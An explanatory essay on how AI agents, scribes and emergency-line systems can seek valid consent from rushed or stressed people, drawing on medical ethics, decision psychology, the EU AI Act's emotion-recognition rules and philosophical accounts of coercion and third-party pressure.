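# How AI systems should seek consent from people under time pressure or stress

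## What consent requires, and the situations in question

Consent is a person's agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon who operates without it commits battery, and a travel agent who charges a customer's card without it commits theft. Informed consent, a stricter form that developed in medicine and medical research during the twentieth century, requires that the person knows what they are agreeing to, can weigh it, and is free to refuse.

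AI systems now need people's consent for some of what they do. A booking agent, software that finds and buys travel at a user's request, needs permission to spend the user's money. A doctor who wants an AI to listen and take notes has to ask the patient first. In New Orleans, an automated voice answers some calls to 911, the American emergency number. Many of these people cannot stop to think because they are in pain, frightened, or have only a few minutes to reach a boarding gate. The rules for seeking consent come mainly from medical ethics, and most of them depend on having time for a conversation.

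### What each element asks of the person seeking consent

Writers on bioethics often divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence (also called capacity) and consent itself (Encyclopedia.com, *Informed Consent*). The *Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission, uses a shorter list.

Disclosure means telling the person what is relevant to their choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three standards that courts have used to decide how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find relevant, and what this particular person would find relevant given their own aims. The last is the most demanding, but an AI with a long record of its user's preferences is unusually well placed to meet it. For example, a booking agent that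 knows its user never flies overnight has less excuse than a stranger would for failing to mention an overnight layover.

Comprehension is separate from disclosure, because people can hear a fact and not take it in. The Belmont Report makes the investigator responsible for finding out whether the person has understood, and this duty grows with the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires actual understanding. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person doesn't use it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent, willing person must also understand what they are authorising. More disclosure can reduce comprehension, since a form that covers every serious risk may be too long for anyone to absorb. The problem is acute in a ten-second spoken request, where each added fact competes for attention with the most important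 one.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* divides it into understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about them, and reaching a choice. The entry also explains that many Western legal systems presume that adults have capacity. The asker's job is therefore to notice signs that it is missing, not to demand proof of it from everyone.

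For consent to be voluntary, whoever seeks it must not add illegitimate pressure. The Belmont Report names two kinds of such pressure. Coercion is an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, while undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward or some other overture. One example it gives of undue influence is threatening to withdraw health services to which the person is otherwise entitled.

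Finally, the person has to express the choice, whether by signing, speaking, or holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle. Private acquiescence is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent as agreement to an act under a certain description, so whoever seeks consent should be able to identify both how the person expressed it and what they agreed to.

A person's refusal of an intervention in their body often stands even when an equally ill-informed agreement would not. Suppose a capable adult refuses safe, urgent surgery because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct him. His decision is uninformed, but doctors still may not restrain him and operate. Time pressure therefore undermines agreement more than refusal, and an AI is wrong to treat a hurried yes and a hurried no as equally doubtful.

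According to the encyclopedia's survey, full, formal consent matters more when an intervention is riskier, more private or more controversial, or when the practitioner has more of a conflict of interest. If it were always required, nobody could ask for consent in a hurry. A nurse with a queue of patients doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle to each one, but she still may not hold down a patient who refuses.

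### Three cases

In an invented case, an airline cancels the second leg of a traveller's journey while she is crossing the terminal with her father, who is on the same booking. The AI agent on her phone finds two seats on a flight that leaves in fifty minutes. The fare is non-refundable, and booking them means giving up the airline's free seats the next morning. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) go through the steps of an airline booking and place the decisive check before the purchase, with the exact itinerary, final price, affected travellers and restrictions shown to the user. They think a bare "shall I proceed?" may be too compressed.

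In one situation, a doctor in an emergency department wants to use an AI note-taker to record the conversation with a patient and draft the clinical note. Doctors used such a tool in 18.2% of the 10,344 emergency encounters analysed in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, discuss a similar request at a routine visit, where the patient has more time and less pain than an emergency patient would. The patient, XY, has declined the recording on the consent form because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor explains that she or he relies on the tool, and asks whether something specific is the matter. XY gives in, and has no questions when the doctor invites them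 at the end of the visit.

In New Orleans, an AI answers some 911 calls about car crashes. According to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), from the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the line, the AI picks up only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Any answer other than yes returns them to the queue for a human. If they say yes, the AI tells them that the agency knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, but may otherwise hang up. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reported the same limits, after several national outlets had repeated a story that AI was replacing the operators.

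### Three things an AI may want agreement to

The traveller's agent is requesting authority to act on her behalf, and its actions can bind her. *Anumati* (2026) notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent commits the person behind the agent, even if that person is unaware of the contract. She needs to know how much authority she is giving the agent and which parts she can take back. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether they had allowed an agent's action, whether it matched what they had wanted, and whether they could undo it.

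An agent may also take many steps on a single yes from the user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an agent that tries to book a restaurant, fails, and moves on to another. The user agreed to a dinner, but the first restaurant now has her address even though she won't be eating there.

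The note-taker collects the patient's data. Any harm comes from later use of that data, since the recording itself does not affect the patient's body or money. Gerke and Simon conclude that the US legal doctrine of informed consent, which concerns treatments and procedures, probably does not oblige a doctor to disclose such a tool. Wiretapping laws may still require consent to the recording. Gerke and Simon cite a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings for a purpose the patients had not agreed to, coaching other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law.

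On the emergency line, an AI listens to the caller and makes the judgments a human would otherwise make. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that patients should be told in plain language that a computer system analysed their data and that they may request human review. This is closer to giving notice and a way to opt out than to asking permission, and it may be a more realistic requirement for an emergency line. OPCD's system does offer a way out, since any answer but yes returns the caller to the human queue, and callers who say yes can still stay on the line if they were involved or know more. But the AI asks them a factual question about a crash, and OPCD's description of the call doesn't include it asking whether they are willing to deal with a machine.

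### The user and the affected third party

Two of these cases involve someone whose agreement is easy to overlook. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between people whose instructions the AI should give weight to and people whose interests it should give weight to. When Claude translates for someone, that person belongs to the first group and the other speaker to the second.

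By that test, the note-taker's user is the doctor. The emergency patient, whose voice and symptoms fill the recording, is an affected third party, and so are the relatives. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, staff pointed out that family members and visiting specialists walk in and out of conversations while the software would be listening. The traveller is a user, but her father is not, even though the agent is about to trade away his seat too. A user can consent for other people only as far as the user has authority to speak for them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a popular AI agent, calls it "asymmetric consent" when one person switches the system on and many others are exposed to it.

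Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents describing AI agents. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of them, but only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge what an agent had done. The audit covered only published material, so undisclosed safeguards may exist. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders, but leave the question open.

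### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

"Under pressure" can mean that a person has little time, is distressed, lacks capacity, or has no acceptable alternative. These conditions often occur together in an ambulance, but each undermines a different element of consent, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

Time pressure limits disclosure because there is not enough time to say everything relevant or to take questions. This can happen even when the person is lucid. *Emergency Verbal Consent for Intrapartum Research* describes women who agreed to take part in research during an emergency in childbirth. They had capacity and appeared to understand what they heard, but could not go through the full consent process. The most ambitious proposals for AI in this area do not help people in this position. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) suggest that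 patients talk a decision through with a language model, at their own convenience, between two conversations with a doctor. This improves understanding by giving patients more time, which is not possible in an emergency.

Distress impairs understanding. An anaesthetist in *Maternity healthcare professionals' experiences of supporting women in decision-making* described listing the risks of an epidural to a woman who was screaming for staff to put it in, and thought she would not have registered even a one-in-two risk of death. *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, a systematic review, also lists emotional stress and physical pain among the factors that impair understanding. The size of this effect under milder stress, such as a traveller's, is an empirical question.

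Impaired capacity is a different problem, because a delirious or heavily sedated patient cannot weigh the choice even when someone explains it calmly and slowly. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* notes that emergency patients may be intubated, cognitively altered or close to death, and that how to seek consent from patients in such states is unresolved. (An intubated patient who is awake may have full capacity and struggle to express a choice only because they cannot speak.) These patients are not typical, though. In the emergency department study of 10,344 encounters, about 87% were in the middle or lower-middle bands of urgency and 85% ended with the patient going home. Most such patients can decide whether a machine may record them.

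Having no acceptable alternative can affect whether consent is voluntary. According to the trauma review, injured patients cannot choose their hospital or doctor, and XY may have had no other clinic to go to. Whether this alone invalidates consent is disputed. If it did, a rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death could never validly accept the drug, which seems absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one reply, that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. The traveller's agent did not cancel her flight, so on this view her consent can be voluntary even though only two seats are left. A hospital that made patients wait longer for refusing the note-taker would itself be narrowing their options.

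These problems overlap, since severe enough pain takes away capacity as well as comprehension, and a rushed explanation is harder to follow. But they need different remedies. A shorter message helps the hurried traveller but not the delirious patient. XY had understood the form quite well and needed a doctor who would put the recorder away.

### The cost of asking and the cost of not asking

Asking for consent takes time and attention that people in these situations lack, and the request can add to their stress. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a review of patients', relatives' and staff's views on research that begins before consent, cites a study in which 62% of patients agreed that being asked about medical research in intensive care was stressful. Most respondents in that study preferred researchers to ask afterwards. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue,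 the habit of saying yes without reading.

Acting without asking causes a different problem. The Belmont Report bases consent on respect for persons, which requires giving people, as far as they are capable, the chance to choose what happens to them. An agent that buys the two seats without asking takes that choice from the traveller and her father, even if it picks exactly what she would have picked. If it stops to explain the fare, the refund terms and the seats available in the morning, she has to stand still and listen, and someone else may buy the two seats in the meantime.

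## How stress and short time affect a decision, and how far an AI can tell

The traveller in the terminal is short of time and probably stressed. Psychologists usually study these conditions separately. In a typical deadline experiment, calm volunteers must choose within a second or a few seconds. In a stress experiment, researchers put volunteers through something unpleasant and then give them an ordinary task. Deadlines have clearer effects than stress on the kind of answer an AI would ask for.

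### Choosing against the clock

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcome in different words changes what people choose. *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021) measured this effect in forty students using small gambles. A participant might start with 60 points and choose between a one-in-four chance of keeping them all and keeping 15 for certain. Some trials described the certain option as "keep 15 points", and others as "lose 45 points". People tend to gamble more after the loss wording. The wording swayed participants more when they had one second to choose than when they had no time limit.

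Eye tracking showed that, under the time limit, participants looked sooner at the cues that predicted a reward and cut short their search for the rest. Roberts and colleagues argue that this may be enough to explain the stronger framing effect, without assuming that emotion overpowered reason. If they are right, a hurried person answers based on whatever they took in first, so a shorter message that starts with the decisive fact should help. It would help much less if haste stopped people from reasoning about facts they had already taken in.

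Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, also found that a one-second limit reduced how much people looked at and strengthened framing effects. In their second experiment, hurried people who saw the loss wording gambled more when the sure option came second. But the first experiment had only 26 usable participants, and the researchers had made no prediction about order, so this is weak evidence for presenting options in any particular order.

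One second is also very short. In a pre-test for *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, researchers gave half of forty participants four seconds to choose and the other half unlimited time. The limit made no difference to the framing effect, though groups of twenty are too small to rule out a moderate one. Four seconds may be enough to read two options shown as pie charts on an uncluttered screen. The traveller has longer, but she is walking and has more to take in.

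Hurried people may also fall back on whatever they usually choose. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, time pressure pushed participants towards the safe option when the gambles offered gains and towards the risky one when they threatened losses. Time pressure may likewise lead people to accept defaults that someone else has set. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gives the example of a taxi passenger who leaves the pre-set tip because their flight is about to depart. Earlier studies that found an effect of defaults reported sizes from small (0.1 standard deviations) to large (0.8), and the features that researchers had recorded explained little of the variation. White proposes decision time as a neglected factor.

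Time pressure makes people take more risk in some situations and less in others, so an AI can't correct for it with a single adjustment. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a meta-analysis, pooled 213 effects from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure increased the preference for risk in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. The direction depended partly on the type of time limit and on how salient and severe the bad outcome was. An agent therefore has no good reason to assume that someone who hurriedly agrees to a non-refundable fare is being reckless.

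### Choosing under stress

The best-known claim about stress is that it makes people act from habit, which comes from two experiments by the psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, published in 2009 and 2010. Volunteers learned that clicking one symbol usually brought a sip of chocolate milk and another a sip of orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. People acting on their goals should now avoid the symbol for the flavor they are sick of, but stressed volunteers kept clicking it, as people acting from habit would. In the 2009 study the effect was large, accounting for about a fifth of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

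If stress makes people fall back on habit, a user who has tapped "approve" two hundred times might, under stress, tap it again even when the request has changed. But the finding has not held up well. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in preregistered studies of 80 and 95 people. Stressed participants held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and gave negative feedback. Their stress levels rose as intended, but the unstressed participants also kept choosing the food they had just eaten their fill of. Since the unstressed group showed no goal-directed behaviour for stress to reduce, the replications could neither confirm nor refute the original claim.

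In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test on 129 people. Half went through a mock job interview before a jury, or did difficult arithmetic with a foot in ice water. The other half did harmless versions of these tasks. Everyone then practised fixed key presses for small sums of money over 784 trials. In a final task, the practised key was sometimes wrong. The habit caused errors and delays in both groups, and stress did not make it stronger. The data were about five times more likely if stress had no effect than if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

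These participants were healthy, mostly young adults whose habits were less than two hours old. Years of dismissing pop-ups might produce stronger habits. Some earlier studies found a shift towards habit only in people with poor working memory or a large rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, although Zwosta and colleagues found no link with cortisol.

Results for other kinds of decision are similarly mixed. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent tendency for stressed people to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) found an effect on risk taking among 75 people. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* found none with either of two stressors. *Risky Decision Making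 Under Stressful Conditions* surveys earlier work and reports that researchers disagree even about whether stress makes men bolder or more cautious.

*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stress impairs metacognitive accuracy, which is how well people's confidence separates their right decisions from their wrong ones. If that holds outside the laboratory, asking "Are you sure?" is a less reliable way to confirm consent when someone is stressed, which is when an AI most wants to confirm it. The person may be sure but mistaken, so the AI would learn more by asking for a fact, such as which airport she is flying to.

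Laboratory stress is mild because ethics committees would not approve stress as severe as a car crash causes. These null results therefore cannot show that a terrified caller thinks as well as a calm one. Smith's *When patients get overwhelmed, informed consent needs rethinking* distinguishes emotional overwhelm from informational overload, and the experiments are a better guide to informational overload. They support keeping a hurried request short and wording and ordering it carefully, but not discounting someone's answer merely because they are stressed.

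### Capacity for one decision

Decision-making capacity concerns one decision at one time, because decisions differ in how much they demand and people's condition changes. Knowing that someone is stressed or facing a deadline is not enough to determine whether they have it. A man with a head injury may be unable to weigh up an operation but able to choose which relative the hospital should call, and an hour later he may be lucid. A single judgement about all his decisions would either deny him choices he can make or leave him with ones he can't. Similarly, a caller reporting a car crash may be unable to follow an explanation of how long the recording is kept but have no difficulty saying whether anyone is trapped.

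The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities, and clinicians commonly use this division. The traveller shows understanding if she can explain that the fare is non-refundable and that by booking she gives up the free seats in the morning. She could describe the cancellation accurately and still lack appreciation if she were convinced that the airline would reinstate the flight just for her.

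Reasoning means comparing the options against what she wants. The agent doesn't have to find her reasons persuasive; she may pay a great deal to avoid a night in the terminal, for example. The remaining ability is expressing a choice and keeping to it long enough for someone to act on it. It is normal for her to change her mind once after learning the price, but switching between yes and no several times without new information is a warning sign.

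A clinician explores these abilities by asking open questions and following up on the answers. Teach-back is a quicker check that mainly covers understanding. The asker explains a point, then asks the person to restate it in their own words. If the answer is wrong, the asker assumes the explanation was at fault and tries a different one. Asking "Do you understand?" is a weak substitute, because a hurried or embarrassed person can say yes without understanding.

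At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, fifteen seconds leaves room for fewer than forty words, including the reply. The agent could say: "You can't get a refund on these seats, and booking them gives up tomorrow's free ones. What happens to tomorrow's seats if I book?" That takes about ten seconds. If the traveller answers "we lose them", the agent has learned that she heard the message and grasped a fact that might change her mind.

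The AI has learned little about her appreciation, and nothing about her reasoning unless she volunteers a reason, such as that her father cannot sleep in an airport. Her answer also doesn't show that her father agrees, or that she will remember the exchange. People who agree to research during a heart attack or stroke often recall little of it. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because a loudspeaker may have drowned out the question, or she may be speaking her third language. A failed check is therefore a reason to explain again or bring in a person, but not enough to justify a finding of incapacity.

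A fifteen-second exchange cannot establish that a person has the capacity to decide. But the law presumes that adults have capacity, so a short exchange usually only needs to allow any signs of incapacity to show.

### What words, voice, timing and setting reveal

An AI can often know exactly how little time someone has, for example from a flight's departure time and the length of the walk to the gate. Distress is harder to detect, and the best evidence is usually what the person says. If someone asks the same question twice, answers a different one, or says "I can't think", the explanation isn't working. These signs are more useful than a stress score, because consent depends on whether the person understands the request, and many stressed people understand perfectly well.

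Voice is a less direct guide to stress. A loud caller may be panicking, hard of hearing, or standing beside a motorway. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeat a concern from the Act that systems for inferring emotions have limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Limited reliability means that a system may give different readings for the same state, and limited specificity means that it can confuse fear with excitement or effort. Poor generalisability is a particular problem on the phone, because developers have often trained and tested these systems on actors' recordings, which differ from spontaneous speech over a bad line.

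The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and within one person, and the Commission warns of discriminatory outcomes. A system trained on one group's calm speech may classify another group's ordinary speech as agitated. People who stammer, or whose speech has been affected by a stroke, are clearly at risk of being misread.

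Response times can mislead, even though they look more objective. In an experiment by Zwosta and colleagues, the stressed group answered more slowly in the final task, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of stress. But the same people had already been slower before the stress began, by more than half a standard deviation. A pause is therefore weak evidence of stress unless the AI knows how quickly that person normally answers. A booking agent may have months of such records, but an AI on an emergency line usually has none for the caller.

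Even a fairly good detector would produce many false alarms if most people were calm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 callers are panicking, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would miss 20 panicking callers and flag the other 80, along with 180 calm ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

The harm these errors do depends on how the AI acts on its reading of the person. If it treats a calm woman as incapable and decides for her, it takes away a choice she was able to make, and she may never find out why. It may also mistake a panicking man for a calm one, accept his yes to something he hasn't taken in, and spend money he can't recover. A wrong reading does little harm if the AI responds only by shortening a sentence or offering a human. So an AI can reasonably use an uncertain reading of someone's mood to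 change how it asks, but that reading is a poor basis for deciding whether the person gets a say.

### The duty to tell people about emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act also regulates systems that read stress from a voice. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice, facial expressions and typing rhythm. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to tell the people exposed to such a system that it is operating.

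The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the notice required by Article 50(3). The deployer must notify everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The notice must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities, and the deployer may give it aloud. Article 50(3) does not require the deployer to explain why the system is in use, though data protection law may. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes are exempt, subject to safeguards. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

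In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission says that inferring emotion from written text does not count as emotion recognition, because text is not biometric data. By that reasoning, an agent that reads "I'm panicking, just tell me what to do" and shortens its reply needs no notice under Article 50(3). It would need one if its deployer had set it up to infer panic from the user's typing speed.

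The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count inferring anger from a raised voice as emotion recognition, but not merely detecting that the voice is raised. One of their examples is a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass them to a human. A phone line that analysed callers' voices for panic in order to transfer them would do much the same, even though its purpose was to help them.

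The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes pain and fatigue because the Act treats them as physical states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the distinction is hard to draw, since people can mistake signs of pain or tiredness for emotion. Stress is hard to classify as one or the other. The Commission wants "emotions" read broadly, and its guidelines on prohibited practices treat measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels as emotion recognition. A deployer that calls its stress detector a purely physical measurement would be taking a risk.

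Emergency lines do not get a general exemption. Under the same guidelines, the ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover voice monitors that analyse emergency calls, but emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools still counts as high-risk. The additional duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the notice duty already applies. Unless the crime exception covered it, a European emergency line that screened callers for panic would have to tell them so at the start of the call, using up seconds and attention that the screening was meant to protect.

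### Assuming stress from the setting

A deployer can avoid most of these difficulties by designing consent requests for the setting. It can assume that anyone rebooking within an hour of departure is rushed and that anyone calling about a crash may be frightened, then give all of them a request that a rushed or frightened person could follow. This does not require analyzing anyone's voice, so it does not trigger Article 50(3), and it treats people with different accents alike.

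The assumption will be wrong about some individuals. In the experiments by Zwosta and colleagues, 12 of the 63 people in the stress group with usable samples showed no substantial rise in cortisol, even though everyone in that group faced a procedure designed to cause stress. Seven of the 65 in the comparison group did show a substantial rise. But a calm traveller who gets the short version loses very little, provided she can ask for the rest.

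The more serious mistakes happen in settings that seem calm. Someone booking a flight three weeks ahead may have learned an hour ago that a parent is dying, and the booking data wouldn't show it. Her words might show it if she mentions the funeral or keeps confusing the dates. The AI can also ask, "Would you like the short version or the details?", which she can answer without telling it how she feels.

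## When a yes given under pressure counts as consent

A patient who will die within a day without surgery can validly consent to the operation, but a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has not consented to losing it. Both understand their situation and neither has a reasonable alternative, so something else must explain why the man did not consent.

The strength of the pressure does not determine whether consent is valid either. In an example from *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, someone who needs money for the mortgage gets an offer of a million pounds for a sofa. The offer may be harder to turn down than a threat of a beating, but only the threat would make the sale invalid.

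### Threats, offers and the baseline

The usual explanation is that the robber makes a threat and the surgeon makes an offer. The modern debate about how to tell threats from offers began with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes. On Nozick's account, coercion occurs when one person tries to stop another from doing something by credibly announcing a consequence that makes it less attractive, and the other person holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

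An offer can have the same structure as a threat, because "do this or I won't do that" fits a shopkeeper as well as a robber. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the person likes less with what would have happened without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. Someone who keeps their wallet normally goes unharmed, so the robber's proposal makes them worse off and is a threat. A patient who refuses surgery dies, but he would also have died if the surgeon had never spoken, so the surgeon's proposal is an offer.

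It is hard to decide which baseline to use when judging whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the standard starting point, used the moral baseline. He held that a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, often because their rights would be violated, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

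Some philosophers want a test of voluntariness that does not depend on moral judgement. *The concept of voluntary consent* counts an act as voluntary if the person intends it and is substantially free of controlling influences. Wertheimer (2012), in *Voluntary Consent*, replied that no value-neutral notion of voluntariness can explain when consent is invalid. Two cases from Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, support him. In both, a guest demands entry to a struggling club's VIP area. The guest threatens to stop coming in the first case and to spread false rumours in the second. Either would cost the club $1,000, so the owner is under equal pressure, but the owner's consent is valid only in the first case.

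David Zimmerman objected in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so wrongness can't be part of its definition. He compared a proposal with what the person would have if the proposer were not blocking something better. By that test, an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute islander makes an ordinary offer, unless the employer is also stopping the islander from building a boat.

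The choice of baseline matters for the traveller whose airline has cancelled her connecting flight. If her own agent proposes the two non-refundable seats, it is making an offer, because she can decline and still take a free seat in the morning. But suppose the airline's agent proposes them. EU law entitles passengers on the flights it covers to re-routing at the earliest opportunity, at the airline's expense. If the airline owes her one of those seats, making her choose between paying now and flying tomorrow leaves her with less than she is owed, even if airlines seldom volunteer the free seat. An agent therefore has to know what a person is entitled to as well as what usually happens.

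### Penalties that nobody announces

According to Dougherty, consent is normally invalid if the person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and if they have a legitimate complaint about how that penalty affects their incentives. A complaint about something else is not enough. For example, if a guest breaks a promise by threatening to stop coming to a club, the club owner has been wronged but still validly consents.

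This account does not require anyone to intend a threat. In one of Dougherty's cases, a person lets a man pinch them because they have heard, accurately, that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse. The consent is invalid even if he said nothing. Similarly, if emergency department staff are known to be brusque with patients who decline an AI note-taker, a patient who agrees only to avoid worse care has not validly consented. Dougherty provisionally holds that a reasonable but mistaken fear of a penalty also invalidates consent.

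So whether XY's yes counts as consent depends on why XY gave in after first declining the recording. Wanting to please the doctor is not duress, but a reasonable fear of a worse appointment would be. If care would be the same either way, the doctor could have removed that fear by saying so at the start.

Philosophers disagree about how severe a penalty for refusing must be to invalidate consent. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, holds that a threat invalidates consent only if the person could not reasonably be expected to resist it. A threat to mock someone unless they hand over money does not meet this threshold. Dougherty holds that even a minor penalty invalidates consent if it caused the person to say yes. Most penalties for refusing an AI's request are small, such as a longer wait or a second prompt, so the two views often lead to different conclusions. Designers should follow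 Dougherty's stricter view, because judging whether a frightened person could have resisted a penalty is guesswork, and removing a small one is usually easy.

### Pressure from someone else

Often the pressure comes from neither the AI nor its deployer. Millum accepts the common view that consent given because of natural misfortune is still valid, so the patient with a ruptured appendix can validly consent. Threats from a third person are harder to judge. Suppose a thug forces a woman to give $500 to a stranger, who doesn't know about the threat and puts the money away. If she later asks for it back, the stranger should return it. Millum infers that she never validly gave it to him, even though he threatened nobody.

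But sometimes acting on such a yes is the best way to help. In another of Millum's cases, a thug will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop him, and she would rather have the tattoo than the beating. Millum thinks that her consent is invalid but that the tattooist may go ahead, because this is a reasonable joint decision, one they would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. If the tattooist could easily do something else that she preferred, he would not be allowed to go ahead.

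The burden on the person receiving consent also matters. Millum imagines a thug who will beat a woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100. She would prefer the buyer to give her the money and let her keep the bicycle, but he needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford to give away $100. He may buy it, because it would be too much to expect him to give her the money or her to take the beating.

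Dougherty would call some of these agreements valid. If a bully will smash your vase unless a bystander smashes your teapot, you can sincerely ask the bystander to do it. You are authorising what you want done in circumstances the bystander can't change. But if the bully demands only that you ask a stranger to pinch you, the pinch itself does you no good. Your request is insincere, and a stranger who knows this would be wrong to act on it.

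Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent is valid if the person's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer, and nothing autonomy-reducing that the recipient has a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, considers someone who hires a bodyguard because of a threat, and treats the agreement to pay the bodyguard as valid. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that consent under third-party coercion is only partly valid. Even if consent is partly valid, an AI agent still has to decide whether to make a booking. *Voluntariness of requests for assisted suicide* similarly argues that voluntariness comes in degrees, but somebody has to decide whether there is enough of it.

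These theories disagree more about whether the traveller's consent is valid than about what her agent should do. Suppose her manager has unlawfully threatened to sack her unless she is at work by nine, and she tells the agent to book. Millum may call her consent invalid and Dougherty would probably call it valid, but both would let the agent buy the seats. Neither would let it sell her a $900 fare when it has found a $300 one that arrives in time. Unlike the man who needs a bicycle, the agent loses nothing by offering the cheaper fare, though its deployer may lose some commission.

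A father may agree only because his daughter will be cross if he doesn't. Millum discusses a sixteen-year-old who joins a medical study because his mother would be angry if he refused, and thinks this pressure is probably too weak to invalidate consent. More serious pressure calls for a private conversation. If a patient's partner keeps answering for her, the doctor can ask her about the recording once the partner has left the room. Millum warns that inquiries can put a victim in more danger if the person threatening her finds out. The doctor can avoid that risk by leaving the recorder off.

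Millum considers the objection that there may be no time for a joint decision. He answers that the recipient should act on how the discussion would probably have ended if both sides had argued in good faith. This is reasonable for a tattooist facing one desperate customer, but riskier for an AI whose deployer profits from a particular answer, because the deployer also influences how the AI imagines the discussion.

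### Duress, undue influence and salvage

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a person can cancel a contract if an improper threat by the other side left them no reasonable alternative. This resembles Wertheimer's test, which he developed by studying how American courts reason. If the threat came from a third party, the victim can still cancel, unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. If a customer tells a seller's AI about a threat, the seller may find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know.

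Undue influence covers unfair persuasion, even without a threat, by someone who dominates the other person or whom that person has reason to trust. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher said he had been arrested, questioned by police and awake for about forty hours when two school officials came to his flat and pressed him to resign immediately. The appeal court let his undue influence claim proceed. It listed warning signs that included insisting on finishing at once, heavily emphasising the dangers of delay, and saying there was no time to consult an adviser.

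The traveller's agent would also have to mention the danger of delay, because the flight really does leave in fifty minutes. The California court was concerned with several of these signs occurring together. An honest deadline is less worrying if the agent states it once and lets her ring her father or a human adviser. (Inventing a deadline is a form of deception.)

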